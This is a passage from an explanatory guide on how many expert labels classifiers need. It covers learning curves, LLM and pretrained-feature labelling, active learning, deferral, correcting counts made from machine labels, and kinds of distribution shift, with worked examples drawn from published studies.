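If the error at 200 labels had been 17%, a difference of two items on a test set of 200, the second doubling would have removed half as much error as the first. The estimated floor would then be 14%, and no number of labels would bring the error down to 10%. Three points are too few for a real project, but a fit to more points can also be fragile when they all come from small numbers of labels.

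*Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers* reports a fitted error curve for a program that distinguished men's samples from women's by their proteins: error = 0.02 + 1.052 × N^(−0.597), where N is the number of training samples. According to this formula, 75 samples give an error of 10%. An error of 5% would take about 390 samples, and 3% about 2,400, so reducing the error from 5% to 3% would take far more additional samples than reducing it from 10% to 5%.

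Some curves do not follow a power law. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) collected learning curves for 265 sets of tabular data (rows and columns of measurements). About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the error rose at some point as labels were added, or that the gains grew when they should have been shrinking. For multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network used on the radar and sonar echoes, the figure was 27.9%. The developers of *scClassify*, a program that identifies cell types, found that a single power law sometimes fitted poorly at small sample sizes, so they fitted two separate ones. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) also reports that such extrapolations vary in accuracy. It is safer to extend the curve by one or two doublings of the number of labels, label that many items, and fit it again.

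### Asking a language model

Using an existing language model without further training requires the fewest expert labels. The user writes the class definitions into an instruction, adds the item, and asks the model to name the class. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can do the same for images. The user pays a fee for each item, has to spend time writing good instructions, and still needs expert labels for testing. This approach is most likely to work when somebody has already written down the experts' rules in ordinary language.

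Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested language models on five collections of text that specialists in finance, law and biomedicine had labelled. They gave the models the specialists' guidelines and 200 items from each collection. The table shows the best result among four general-purpose models with a plain instruction.

| What the model had to classify | Agreement with the experts' labels |
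|---|---|
| Clauses in contracts | 86.5% |
| Parts of research abstracts on COVID-19 | 79.5% |
| Statements by the US central bank | 71.5% |
| Relations between names in financial reports | 67.5% |
| The function of passages in court decisions | 47.0% |

With 200 items, each figure is uncertain by 5 to 7 points, which is small compared with the differences between tasks. The two legal tasks are at opposite ends of the table, so a model's general skill at law would not have predicted either score. When Tseng's team told the models to reason step by step, every model's average fell by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The team also had three models discuss the items they disagreed on. Accuracy rose and the models ended up agreeing almost perfectly, but they sometimes settled on a wrong answer when one of them had started with the right one. Agreement between language models is therefore weak evidence that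 a label is correct.

The models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones would probably score higher, but better models cannot fix unclear definitions. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examines evaluative language, meaning words that express approval or disapproval. Agreement was too low to train a classifier on either the human or the machine labels, partly because the guidelines did not make clear whether to count evaluations that a sentence only implies. The human annotators were also all non-native speakers of English, and native speakers might have agreed more.

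### A small classifier on a pretrained network's features

Pretraining means training a large network on a big general collection before using any expert labels. Just before its output layer, the network represents each item as a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. A project can run its items through the network once, save the features, and train a small classifier on them while the large network's weights stay frozen. If the classifier is linear, it is the same as the sigmoid perceptron in the radar study. With 384 features it has 385 adjustable weights, and an ordinary computer can train it in minutes.

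Xie and colleagues took their features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on about 142 million unlabeled images, not specifically astronomical ones. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 score of a class combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's assignments to that class that are correct.

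| Task | Labels in the small budget | Always the commoner class | Frozen features | Last part of the network also trained | Frozen features, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth or with visible features | 766 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Seen edge-on or not | 873 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Round or cigar-shaped | 422 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Spiral arms or not | 405 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

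On the first three tasks, a few hundred labels produced a usable classifier, and training on the full label sets, which were a hundred times larger, removed a half to two thirds of the remaining shortfall. These classifiers had a hidden layer of 128 units, and they beat a purely linear classifier by 0.04 to 0.23 in every paired run on the small label sets. Real performance would probably be lower, because the "correct" labels were another network's confident predictions, and Xie's team left out the galaxies on which that network was unsure.

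The material used for pretraining makes a large difference to accuracy. *AION-1* (2025) compares several networks on about 8,000 galaxies in ten classes, with some 6,400 of them used for training. A classifier on features from a large DINOv2, which was pretrained on general photographs, got 71.4% right, while a network trained from random weights on the same galaxies got 80.0%. Networks pretrained on astronomical data did better than both. Features from AION-1 reached 87.2%, and Zoobot, pretrained on about 300,000 galaxies that volunteers had labelled, reached 89.6%.

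In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) estimated how many labels pretrained networks save on chest X-rays. They trained linear classifiers on frozen features for 21 findings, fitted power laws to the results from small training sets, and used these to predict how many positive examples were needed for an AUC of 0.90. For scarring of the lungs, the predicted number was 2,545 with a network pretrained on everyday photographs, 104 with one pretrained on medical images alone, and 24 and 8 with two others pretrained on X-rays and accompanying text. Each positive example came with five negative ones, so 8 positive examples meant 48 labels in total. For broken collarbones, no network had an AUC above 0.74, and the predicted number of positive examples ranged from 172,000 to over a million.

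Nechaev and colleagues conclude that such extrapolations are reliable, but their results suggest more caution. For collapsed lung tissue, the fit for one network predicted an AUC of 0.90 with 67 positive cases, but the measured AUC with all available cases was 0.81. A shortage of cases might explain such a gap for rare findings, but collapsed lung tissue is common. The very small numbers of cases may also understate how many labels the networks pretrained on text needed, because a program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If the pretraining text included those reports, the networks had in effect already been trained on much of the information in the labels.

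In pathology, where specialists examine stained tissue under a microscope, pretrained networks give useful results with only a few labels. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that a network called Virchow had an average macro-F1 of 0.72 over a range of tasks with 16 labels per class. A linear classifier trained without that limit reached 0.83.

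### Fine-tuning

When more labels stop helping a classifier on frozen features, the features may lack information the task requires. Fine-tuning changes the features by replacing the pretrained network's output layer and continuing to train the network on the project's own labels. The training steps are usually small so that a few hundred examples do not overwrite what the network has learned. Xie's team first trained only the new classifier for one round. They then also trained the last part of the large network for up to four more rounds, at a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the classifier's.

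As the table shows, fine-tuning barely improved the results with 400 to 900 labels. The differences on the first three tasks were within the variation between runs. On the spiral task the score rose slightly, but the share of armless galaxies that the network recognised fell from 27% to 10%. Fine-tuning also takes more computation, because every training step has to run the large network instead of reusing saved features.

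Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a variant that trains fewer weights. It freezes each large table of weights W and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the network computes with W + BA. If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds about a million weights. Thin tables of width 8 hold 2 × 1,024 × 8 = 16,384 weights between them, or 1.6% as many. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) cites a comparison of four pathology networks on 20 collections of images, in which LoRA was more effective than a linear classifier on frozen features, full fine-tuning or training without pretraining. The advantage probably depends on having enough labels.

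Researchers can also adapt the features before the expert labels come in. The pathology study with Virchow trained several networks further to make their features depend less on the stain and the scanner. With 16 labels per class, this raised the average score from 0.718 to 0.737 for Virchow and from 0.718 to 0.725 for another network, Phikon-v2. The gains are small, but they required no extra labelling from pathologists for the new task. Before this training, Phikon-v2's features grouped one set of images by medical centre and not by whether the tissue contained cancer, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

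### Training from random weights

Training from scratch is the oldest method, and for images it needs the most labels. How many depends on the type of network. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, made with a program that also gives the exact probability of each class. The study could therefore measure how far a network's predicted probabilities were from the best possible ones. For a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over an image, the gap shrank from 0.160 to 0.026 as the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 pictures. For a vision transformer, which has to learn from the data how the parts of an image relate, it fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. Without pretraining, a transformer is therefore a poor choice unless the project has a very large number of labels.

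Part of any network's error comes from inherently ambiguous items, and no amount of training removes it. In the same experiments, the total error could look flat while the avoidable part was still falling. More labels may therefore still help even when the learning curve looks flat.

For tabular data, training from scratch is still normal and takes very little computation. The radar and sonar networks used a few dozen numbers that people had already chosen well. Pretraining is difficult here because, as Yan and colleagues point out, the columns of one table often have no counterpart in another. TabPFN and similar networks avoid this problem by pretraining on many artificial tables. Older methods are also worth trying before any network. Only 1.5% of the decision-tree learning curves in Yan's collection were ill-behaved, which makes it easier to predict how much another hundred labels would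 help. In the radar study, a decision tree came within about two points of the average network.

### Which items the experts should label

The first expert labels should go to a test set, which should be a random sample of the items the network will have to classify, drawn before any training. The remaining labels can go to whichever items help training most.

Random selection is also a reasonable start for training, but most of the labels go to common, easy items. Stratified selection divides the items into groups that a non-expert can recognise, such as the recording site or the season, and takes a fixed number from each. A project on bird calls might take 30 recordings from each of 20 sites so that its training set includes the noisy site beside the river. Gorman and Sejnowski selected echoes by angle in much the same way. Stratification can change the share of each class in the training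 set, which distorts the network's output probabilities. Weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this. If experts labelled every recording from a rare habitat and one in ten from the other habitats, each labelled recording from the other habitats should count ten times as much as one from the rare habitat.

Active learning uses the network's predictions to choose which items experts label. The project first trains the network on a small random set of labelled items. It then runs the network on the unlabelled items, sends experts the ones with the least certain predictions, and trains the network again with the new labels. This cycle repeats until no more labels are available or the score stops improving. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), a catalogue of more than 41,000 galaxies, used such a cycle with Zoobot while volunteers were classifying the images.

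A network can be uncertain about an item because it was trained on too few similar items or because the item itself is ambiguous. Labels on similar items help in the first case, but in the second, experts spend their time on items such as blurred images, about which they will disagree anyway. Khorasani and colleagues report that active learning worked better when they could distinguish these two causes, but they knew the exact probabilities, which are not available in real projects. A network trained on 50 labels may also misclassify a whole class with high confidence, and active learning will then never select items from that class for labelling. Adding some random items to every batch reduces this risk.

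Actively chosen items cannot serve as a test set, because the network's uncertainty determined which items were chosen. Suppose a network classifies 95% of 10,000 items correctly, with 70% accuracy on the 1,000 items it is least certain about and 97.8% on the other 9,000. Testing on the uncertain items would give an accuracy of 70%, while moving them into the training set and testing on the rest would give 97.8%. Comparing two networks on the uncertain items would also be unfair, because items that are difficult for the first network may not be difficult for the second. Weighting can correct the accuracy estimate if every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection, but the usual rule of taking the 1,000 least certain items gives the others no chance.

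Less obvious choices cause the same problem. To keep their volunteers interested, Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, did not show them the smaller and fainter galaxies, which mostly look like blobs. Their catalogue still includes Zoobot's classifications of 184,395 such galaxies. They looked at examples and thought the network worked about as well on these galaxies, but they make no claim about its accuracy on them because they have no labels to test it with.

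### Altered copies and second labels

Augmentation adds altered copies of labelled items to the training set, so each expert label yields several training examples. A rotated picture of a galaxy still shows the same type of galaxy, and a bird call with rain added in the background is still the same call. The expert's label must still be correct after the change, so choosing changes takes some knowledge of the field. Raising the pitch of a call, for example, might make it sound like another species. Nechaev and colleagues trained on random crops that covered 3% to 33% of the X-ray. A crop of that size can miss the collarbone and still carry the label "fracture", which may have contributed to the poor results for that finding. Few changes are safe for tabular data, because altering one measurement can produce a combination of values that no patient could have.

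Two experts can also label the same item, but, as with several scans of one patient, two labels on one item add less information than two labels on different items. If the experts' labels have a correlation of ρ, the two labels count as about 2/(1 + ρ) independent ones, so the second adds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) of what a first label on a new item would add. When the two experts assign each class at the same rate, ρ equals kappa. The second label then adds about 0.27 of what a new one would with a kappa of 0.57, and about 0.67 with a kappa of 0.2. This is only a rough guide, since it treats training as estimating an average.

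If unlabelled items are free, it is better to label new ones than to add second labels to old ones. If obtaining a new item costs as much as *c* labels, in addition to the label itself, a second label on an old item is the better purchase when *c* is greater than 2ρ/(1 − ρ). This threshold is about 2.7 for a kappa of 0.57 and 0.5 for a kappa of 0.2. Photographs from an automatic wildlife camera cost almost nothing, so first labels are the better choice. A tissue sample from a patient with a rare disease may cost more than several pathologists' opinions, so a second label may be better. Second labels are also worthwhile in a very rare class, where one mistake among ten examples makes a noticeable difference.

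Walmsley and colleagues had plenty of galaxies, so the Euclid project asked for only five volunteers' answers on most of its 114,000, whereas earlier Galaxy Zoo projects had typically collected 40 for each. This made the labels noisier but allowed the project to cover many more galaxies. The researchers call the benefit of this trade a hypothesis, and they trained the network to account for the labels' uncertainty. One way to do this is to train on the share of votes for each class instead of the winning class. When Khorasani and colleagues trained on the exact class probabilities of their artificial images, accuracy was higher at four of five training-set sizes, by up to about one percentage point, and the networks were almost perfectly calibrated. Votes from five people give a much rougher estimate of those probabilities, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

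For testing, by contrast, Walmsley's team collected 25 answers for each of 3,500 randomly chosen galaxies. Some labels were still uncertain. When close to half of the volunteers see a feature, the majority answer depends on chance, and the team showed by simulation that even a perfect network would be marked wrong on some of these galaxies.

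## Sharing the work with experts and correcting counts made from machine labels

A network rarely labels every item. More often, it labels the items on which it is confident and leaves the rest to experts, a practice called deferral. Deferral lets a project use a network that is not accurate enough to label everything, as long as the network tends to be less confident on the items it gets wrong.

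### Choosing which items to defer

With several classes, the usual measure of confidence is the highest class probability in the network's output. With a single output, like the radar network's, it is the distance from 0.5, so outputs of 0.02 and 0.98 are equally confident. A project can then set up deferral as follows:

1. Run the network on labelled items that played no part in its training, drawn at random from the kind of items it will have to classify.
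2. Rank these items by confidence.
3. For each possible threshold, work out what share of the items lies above it and how accurate the network is on that share. Plotting one against the other gives the accuracy curve.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the accuracy is acceptable.
5. Check the result on a separate test set.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

| Threshold | Items automated | Errors among them | Accuracy on the automated share | Accuracy on the items added at this step |
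|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 99.0% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 12 | 98.0% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 32 | 96.0% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 58 | 93.6% | 74% |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 90.0% | 58% |

The network does not have to be well calibrated for this to work, because the project measures the accuracy above each threshold directly.

The last column is the most useful for choosing a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 reduces accuracy on the automated share by only 2.4 points, but the network gets 26 of the 100 additional items wrong. Whether an expert would do better depends on the expert's error rate on those items, which are often difficult for people too. Suppose experts usually mislabel 5% of items but mislabel 15% of the 200 items below the 0.80 threshold. The network then makes 32 errors and the experts make 30, for a total of 62. A project that assumed the experts'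 usual error rate would expect 42.

One confidence threshold may not suit every class. The Quoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys* describes a wildlife project whose program recognises Tasmanian devils and wombats confidently but is less sure about bandicoots. If the threshold is too low, the program reports a brown rock as a wallaby, and if it is too high, it leaves real animals unidentified. People at The Quoin then check the program's identifications.

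Deferral misses mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, so experts should also label a few randomly chosen items that the model would otherwise label alone. The confidence threshold for deferral can also become unsuitable when the data change.

### Three million photographs from the Serengeti

In *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (2017), Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues applied deferral to the Snapshot Serengeti project. The project's 225 motion-triggered cameras in Tanzania had taken 3.2 million pictures, about 75% of which showed no animal. Volunteers supplied nearly all the labels, and a program combined their answers. Experts had labelled only about 4,000 of the 1.2 million bursts of pictures. On those bursts, the volunteers' species labels matched the experts' 96.6% of the time.

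One network separated the empty pictures from those with animals. Nine others then named the species, and their averaged outputs were right on 94.9% of the expert-labelled test pictures. To match the volunteers' accuracy of 96.6%, the team accepted the networks' answers only above a confidence threshold of 43%, which 97.2% of the animal pictures passed. Because 75% of all the pictures were empty, the networks could handle 75% + 0.972 × 25% = 99.3% of the whole collection. For counting the animals, matching the volunteers' accuracy of 90.0% required a threshold of 79%, which only 44.5% of the animal pictures passed.

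The figure of 99.3% depends mostly on the first network, whose task had no expert labels. This network agreed with the volunteers on 96.8% of its test pictures, and the team assumed that the volunteers were 96.6% accurate on this task too. The test set also had equal numbers of empty and animal pictures, unlike the full collection. If the network made errors at the same rate on both kinds, it would discard about 24,000 of the collection's animal pictures and pass about 78,000 empty ones to networks that had no class for "empty". Some of these apparent errors would be mistakes in the labels, because the volunteers labelled whole bursts and an animal may be visible in only one picture of a burst.

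Norouzzadeh's team estimated that the system would save over 17,000 hours of work. They multiplied the number of pictures it would label automatically by the volunteers' average time of about 20 seconds per picture. They did not time anyone using the system, and wrote that the real saving still had to be measured. They also wanted to know whether the network's suggestions would lead people to accept wrong labels or to notice animals they would otherwise have missed.

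Some newer systems label pictures without human review. One, tested in a Washington State University study and described in AcademicJobs' *WSU's AI Revolution*, uses one program to find the animals and another, SpeciesNet, to name them. The researchers applied confidence thresholds of 50%, 85% and 95%. In The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), they report that the machine labels produced accurate statistical models, although human review is still often the last step before analysis. The reduction "from Months to Days" in the AcademicJobs headline is a journalist's phrase, not a measured saving. Measuring the saving would require timing experts on similar batches of pictures with and without the network, and including the hours spent on test labels, thresholds and corrections.

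### Why accurate labels can give wrong totals

Many projects need only an overall figure, such as the share of photographs that show a zebra or the share of patients with a disease. Running the network on every item and counting the positive answers can give a figure that is far off, even if nearly all the labels are right.

The best radar network had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 88.9%, so its false-positive rate, the share of negative items that it labels positive, was 11.1%. Suppose a network with these rates classifies a set of items of which 10% are positive. It labels all of those correctly, but it also labels 11.1% of the negative items as positive, which is another 10% of the set. The reported share of positives is therefore 20%, twice the true share, although 90% of the labels are correct.

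| True share of positives | 1% | 10% | 50% | 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 89% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| Reported share of positives | 12% | 20% | 56% | 84% |

The last column has the same mix of classes as the radar test set, where the network's count was nearly right. But the same network would be useless for estimating how common a rare class is.

A network that also misses some positives makes errors in both directions, and these cancel out only when positives make up a particular share of the items. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) explains that the network overestimates the share of positives when the true share is below that point and underestimates it when the true share is above. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the errors cancel out when half the items are positive. On a validation set with an even mix, the total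 would therefore be correct and would not reveal the problem.

### Correcting a count with known error rates

If the two rates are known, the correction is simple. Let *p* be the true share of positives, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *r* the share that the network reports. The reported positives are the true positives that the network finds plus the negatives that it gets wrong:

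r = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives r − f = p × (s − f), and therefore

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

This is the adjusted count. In the example, it gives (0.20 − 0.111)/(1 − 0.111) = 0.10, which is the true share. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), the formula dates to at least 1966. A project can estimate the two rates by cross-validation on its training data, as *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (2019) describes.

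The adjusted count relies on both rates being the same in the new data as in the data used to estimate them. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) derives this from the assumption that items within each class look the same as before, which is the definition of label shift. If the false-positive rate in the new data is actually 15%, the network reports 23.5% and the adjusted count is 13.9%. This is better than no correction but still wrong, and the error can't be detected from the reported share alone.

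Even if the rates have not changed, they have to be estimated accurately. The radar test set contained only 27 bad echoes, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 28%. For a reported share of 20%, the adjusted share would be 17% at one end of that range and −11% at the other. A negative share is impossible, and usually means that the rates are badly estimated or have changed. Errors get larger as *s* and *f* get closer, because the correction divides by the difference between them.

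In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues applied a version of this correction to plankton counts. An underwater instrument at Woods Hole in Massachusetts had photographed particles, and a network trained on images taken up to 2012 sorted them into plankton and other organic matter. The team estimated the network's error rates from 421,238 labelled images from 2013 and used them to correct its count for 2014, when the proportion of plankton was different. People had also labelled the 2014 images, so the team could compare both results with the true number. The corrected interval contained that number, while the uncorrected count was wrong.

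### Correcting a count with new expert labels

A safer method is to have experts label a random sample of the new items themselves. The sample then shows how far off the network is on these data, and there is no need to assume that its error rates have stayed the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues call their general method prediction-powered inference. For a simple share, as they point out, it is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians have long used:

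corrected share = machine share on all items − (machine share on the sample − expert share on the sample)

In an invented example, a network labels 10,000 items and classifies 30% as positive. Experts label 300 other items drawn at random from the same source. Of these 300, the network classifies 93 (31%) as positive and the experts 78 (26%). They disagree on 27 items: 21 that only the network called positive and 6 that only the experts did.

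1. The network overestimates the share on the sample by (21 − 6)/300 = 0.05, so the corrected share is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.
2. For each sampled item, the difference between the network's label and the expert's is +1, −1 or 0. The variance of these differences is 27/300 − 0.05² = 0.0875.
3. The variance of the machine labels on the 10,000 items is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.
4. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0875/300 + 0.21/10,000), or about 0.035.

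The 300 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 0.26 with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74/300), or about 0.050. Reaching a margin of 0.035 without the network would take about 615 expert labels, so using the network narrowed the margin roughly as much as doubling the number of expert labels would have.

The gain in precision comes from the second step, because the differences between the network and the experts are mostly zero, while the experts' labels vary widely from item to item, with a variance of 0.19. More machine labels would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 sampled items. If a network often disagrees with the experts, using it can make the estimate less precise than using the expert labels alone.

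A later version avoids this by giving the machine labels a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a form that multiplies both machine shares in the formula by λ. A weight of 0 leaves out the machine labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a well-chosen weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from the experts' labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.72, which gives a share of 0.253 with a margin of 0.031.

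The number of labels this saves varies widely. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labels with the network's help and 449 without it. The numbers were 21 and 35 for deforestation in the Amazon, and 5,569 and 6,653 for a question about income and health insurance. In all their applications, treating the machine labels as correct gave an interval that missed the true value. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers software for calculating in advance how many labels a project needs.

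As with any test set, the expert sample must not include items used to train the network. It must also be random, so items deferred to experts do not qualify. A related method, design-based supervised learning, allows some items to be more likely to be selected than others, as long as every item's chance of selection is known and not close to zero.

### When machine labels reverse a conclusion

Researchers often want to compare groups, for example to find out whether a disease is more common in one region than in another. If the network has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both groups, the formula for the reported share gives

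r₁ − r₂ = (s − f) × (p₁ − p₂)

The reported difference is then smaller than the true one but has the same sign, as long as the sensitivity is higher than the false-positive rate. A large study would still show which group has the higher share.

This no longer holds if the rates differ between the groups. Suppose a species of antelope appears in 12% of photographs from wet sites and 8% of those from dry sites. A network finds every antelope, but it also wrongly reports antelopes in 2% of the other photographs from wet sites and 8% of the others from dry sites, where the grass is the same colour as the animal. It therefore reports antelopes in 13.8% of all photographs from wet sites and 15.4% of those from dry sites, so the dry sites seem to have more antelopes. With equal numbers of photographs from both kinds of site, more than 95% of the labels are still correct.

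*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that labels with 95% accuracy can cause an arbitrarily large bias if the errors are related to what is being studied. A simple difference in shares between two groups of equal size can be off by at most 10 percentage points when 5% of all labels are wrong, but many of the differences that researchers study are smaller than that.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a medical study of 10,000 patients in which a program reads the notes to identify who had a bad reaction to a drug. The true effect of the new drug on the log-odds of a reaction was 1.0.

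| Errors of the simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes on 15% of patients | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller was closer to the truth than one of the other two and about as far off as the third. No test of overall accuracy would have shown which of the two more accurate labellers makes the drug look safer than it is.

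Yang and Wang also repeated two published studies with language models in place of the human labellers. In a trial of a reading programme for schoolchildren, human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight language models gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35, all statistically significant. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the largest effect. In a study of Russian state television, human labels had shown that broadcasts tended to credit officials with good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced this result, while labels from others suggested that broadcasts were more likely to blame officials for bad news.

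Two studies cannot show how common such reversals are. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues made the largest count in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. They ran each test once with human labels and then with labels from 18 language models, using several instructions per task. Where the human labels showed a significant difference, the machine labels showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in about 4% of cases for the best models and 16% for the worst. Other errors were much more common. GPT-4o, the best general-purpose model, missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and found a difference in 26% of the cases where they showed none.

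Baumann's team combine these errors into one risk of a wrong conclusion, which ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. These figures need some caution, because a result counts as wrong if the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the machine labels 0.06, although the two hardly differ. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. The researchers also made up about half of the comparisons, for example by splitting texts by whether they contained a certain word. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, since more accurate labels generally meant fewer wrong conclusions. But one task still had a 50% risk despite an F1 score of 0.93. Passing the alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues did not guarantee a correct conclusion either, which makes sense, because that test does not examine whether errors differ between the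 groups being compared.

Correction with expert labels reduces false positives, but it can also miss more real differences. When Baumann and colleagues replaced some machine labels with human ones without further correction, 30% to 38% of the tests with no real difference still came out significant. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, the figure was about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method also reduced false positives, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture of human and machine labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average.

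This seems to contradict the savings that Angelopoulos and colleagues found, probably because Baumann's collections were small. The tasks averaged about 3,900 texts, so 1,000 human labels already covered a large part of each collection and the machine labels could add little. The corrections are more useful when there are hundreds of unlabelled items for every expert label, as with galaxies or wildlife photographs.

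Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found on three datasets that the choice of labelling method could reverse the sign of a result. Correcting the results with expert labels made them valid but less precise. Combining several language models before the correction regained much of the lost precision. They advise making the correction even when repeated runs agree, because a model can make the same error every time. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that the precision of the corrected estimate also depends on whether a project keeps the model's probabilities or only its top answer.

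To compare groups, experts should label enough items from each group to correct its share separately. In the antelope example, 300 labels from the wet sites alone would show a false-positive rate of about 2% and would not reveal the problem at the dry sites.

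## The kinds of distribution shift and what each does to the error rate

Users of the antelope network drew wrong conclusions because its false-positive rate differed between the wet and dry sites. Error rates can also differ between the training setting and a new one, and each method for estimating or correcting them works only for certain kinds of change in the data.

The joint distribution p(x, y) is the probability of meeting an item with the input x and the label y. There are two ways to split it into factors:

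p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs, p(y | x) the probability of each label for a given input, p(y) the share of each class, and p(x | y) the distribution of inputs within a class. Each of the three kinds of shift changes a different factor.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | An eye clinic takes more of its photographs with an old camera that blurs them |
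| Label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | Flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms are the same as in summer |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | Often p(x) | A hospital starts to count borderline X-rays as diseased |

Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y) / p(x), links the factors, so a change in one usually changes others. Suppose one kind of radar echo is equally common among good and bad echoes. Its chance of being good equals the share of all echoes that are good, whether that is 50%, 82% or 10%. A label shift therefore changes p(y | x) for ambiguous inputs like this one, even though the definition of a good echo stays the same. A sharp photograph of a zebra is unambiguous, and it shows a zebra however rare zebras are. If every input determines its label in this way, a label shift is also a covariate shift. A change in the class shares generally can't be both when the classes overlap.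 A concept shift can accompany either a label shift or a covariate shift.

A change in p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, is weak evidence that the labellers have changed their rules. If a new scanner makes the same disease look different, the relationship between images and labels can change while the radiologists grade exactly as before. Ianatchkova's student thesis, *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (2026), separates a patient's true state from the label that someone assigns. Under this distinction, the labelling has changed only if the same true state now gets a different label. This is harder to test than to define because the true state is usually unknown.

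### A different mix of inputs

Suppose a network that grades retinal photographs is wrong on 2% of clear images and 20% of blurred ones. At the clinic that supplied its training data, 10% of the images are blurred, so the total error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. At another clinic, 60% are blurred, and the total error is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%. The error more than triples, although the same network is as accurate as before on each kind of image. A covariate shift can also lower the error, which would be 2% at a clinic with only clear images.

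The same arithmetic gives a way to predict the new error from old test labels. Let e(x) be the chance that the network is wrong on the input x. It depends only on the network and on p(y | x), and neither changes in a covariate shift. Write p_S for the training setting (the source) and p_T for the target setting. The error in the target setting is the sum of p_T(x) × e(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_S(x) gives

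Σ p_T(x) × e(x) = Σ p_S(x) × w(x) × e(x), with w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training setting in which each item has the weight w(x), a method called importance weighting. In the example, a clear image has a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and a blurred one has a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If a test set from the old clinic has 900 clear images with 18 errors and 100 blurred ones with 20 errors, the weighted error is (18 × 0.44 + 20 × 6)/1,000 = 12.8%, which is the error rate at the new clinic.

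A project can use the same weights in training. Each blurred image then counts 13.5 times as much as a clear one, so training reduces the error expected at the new clinic. This should help most when the network is too small to do well on both kinds of image.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends almost entirely on the 100 blurred images. Its 95% margin is about 5 percentage points either way. About 190 labelled images from the new clinic would give an equally precise estimate without any assumption about the kind of shift. The weights were also unusually easy to find, because the example has only two kinds of input. In practice, nobody can count how often each possible photograph occurs, so the weights have to be estimated, which adds further error.

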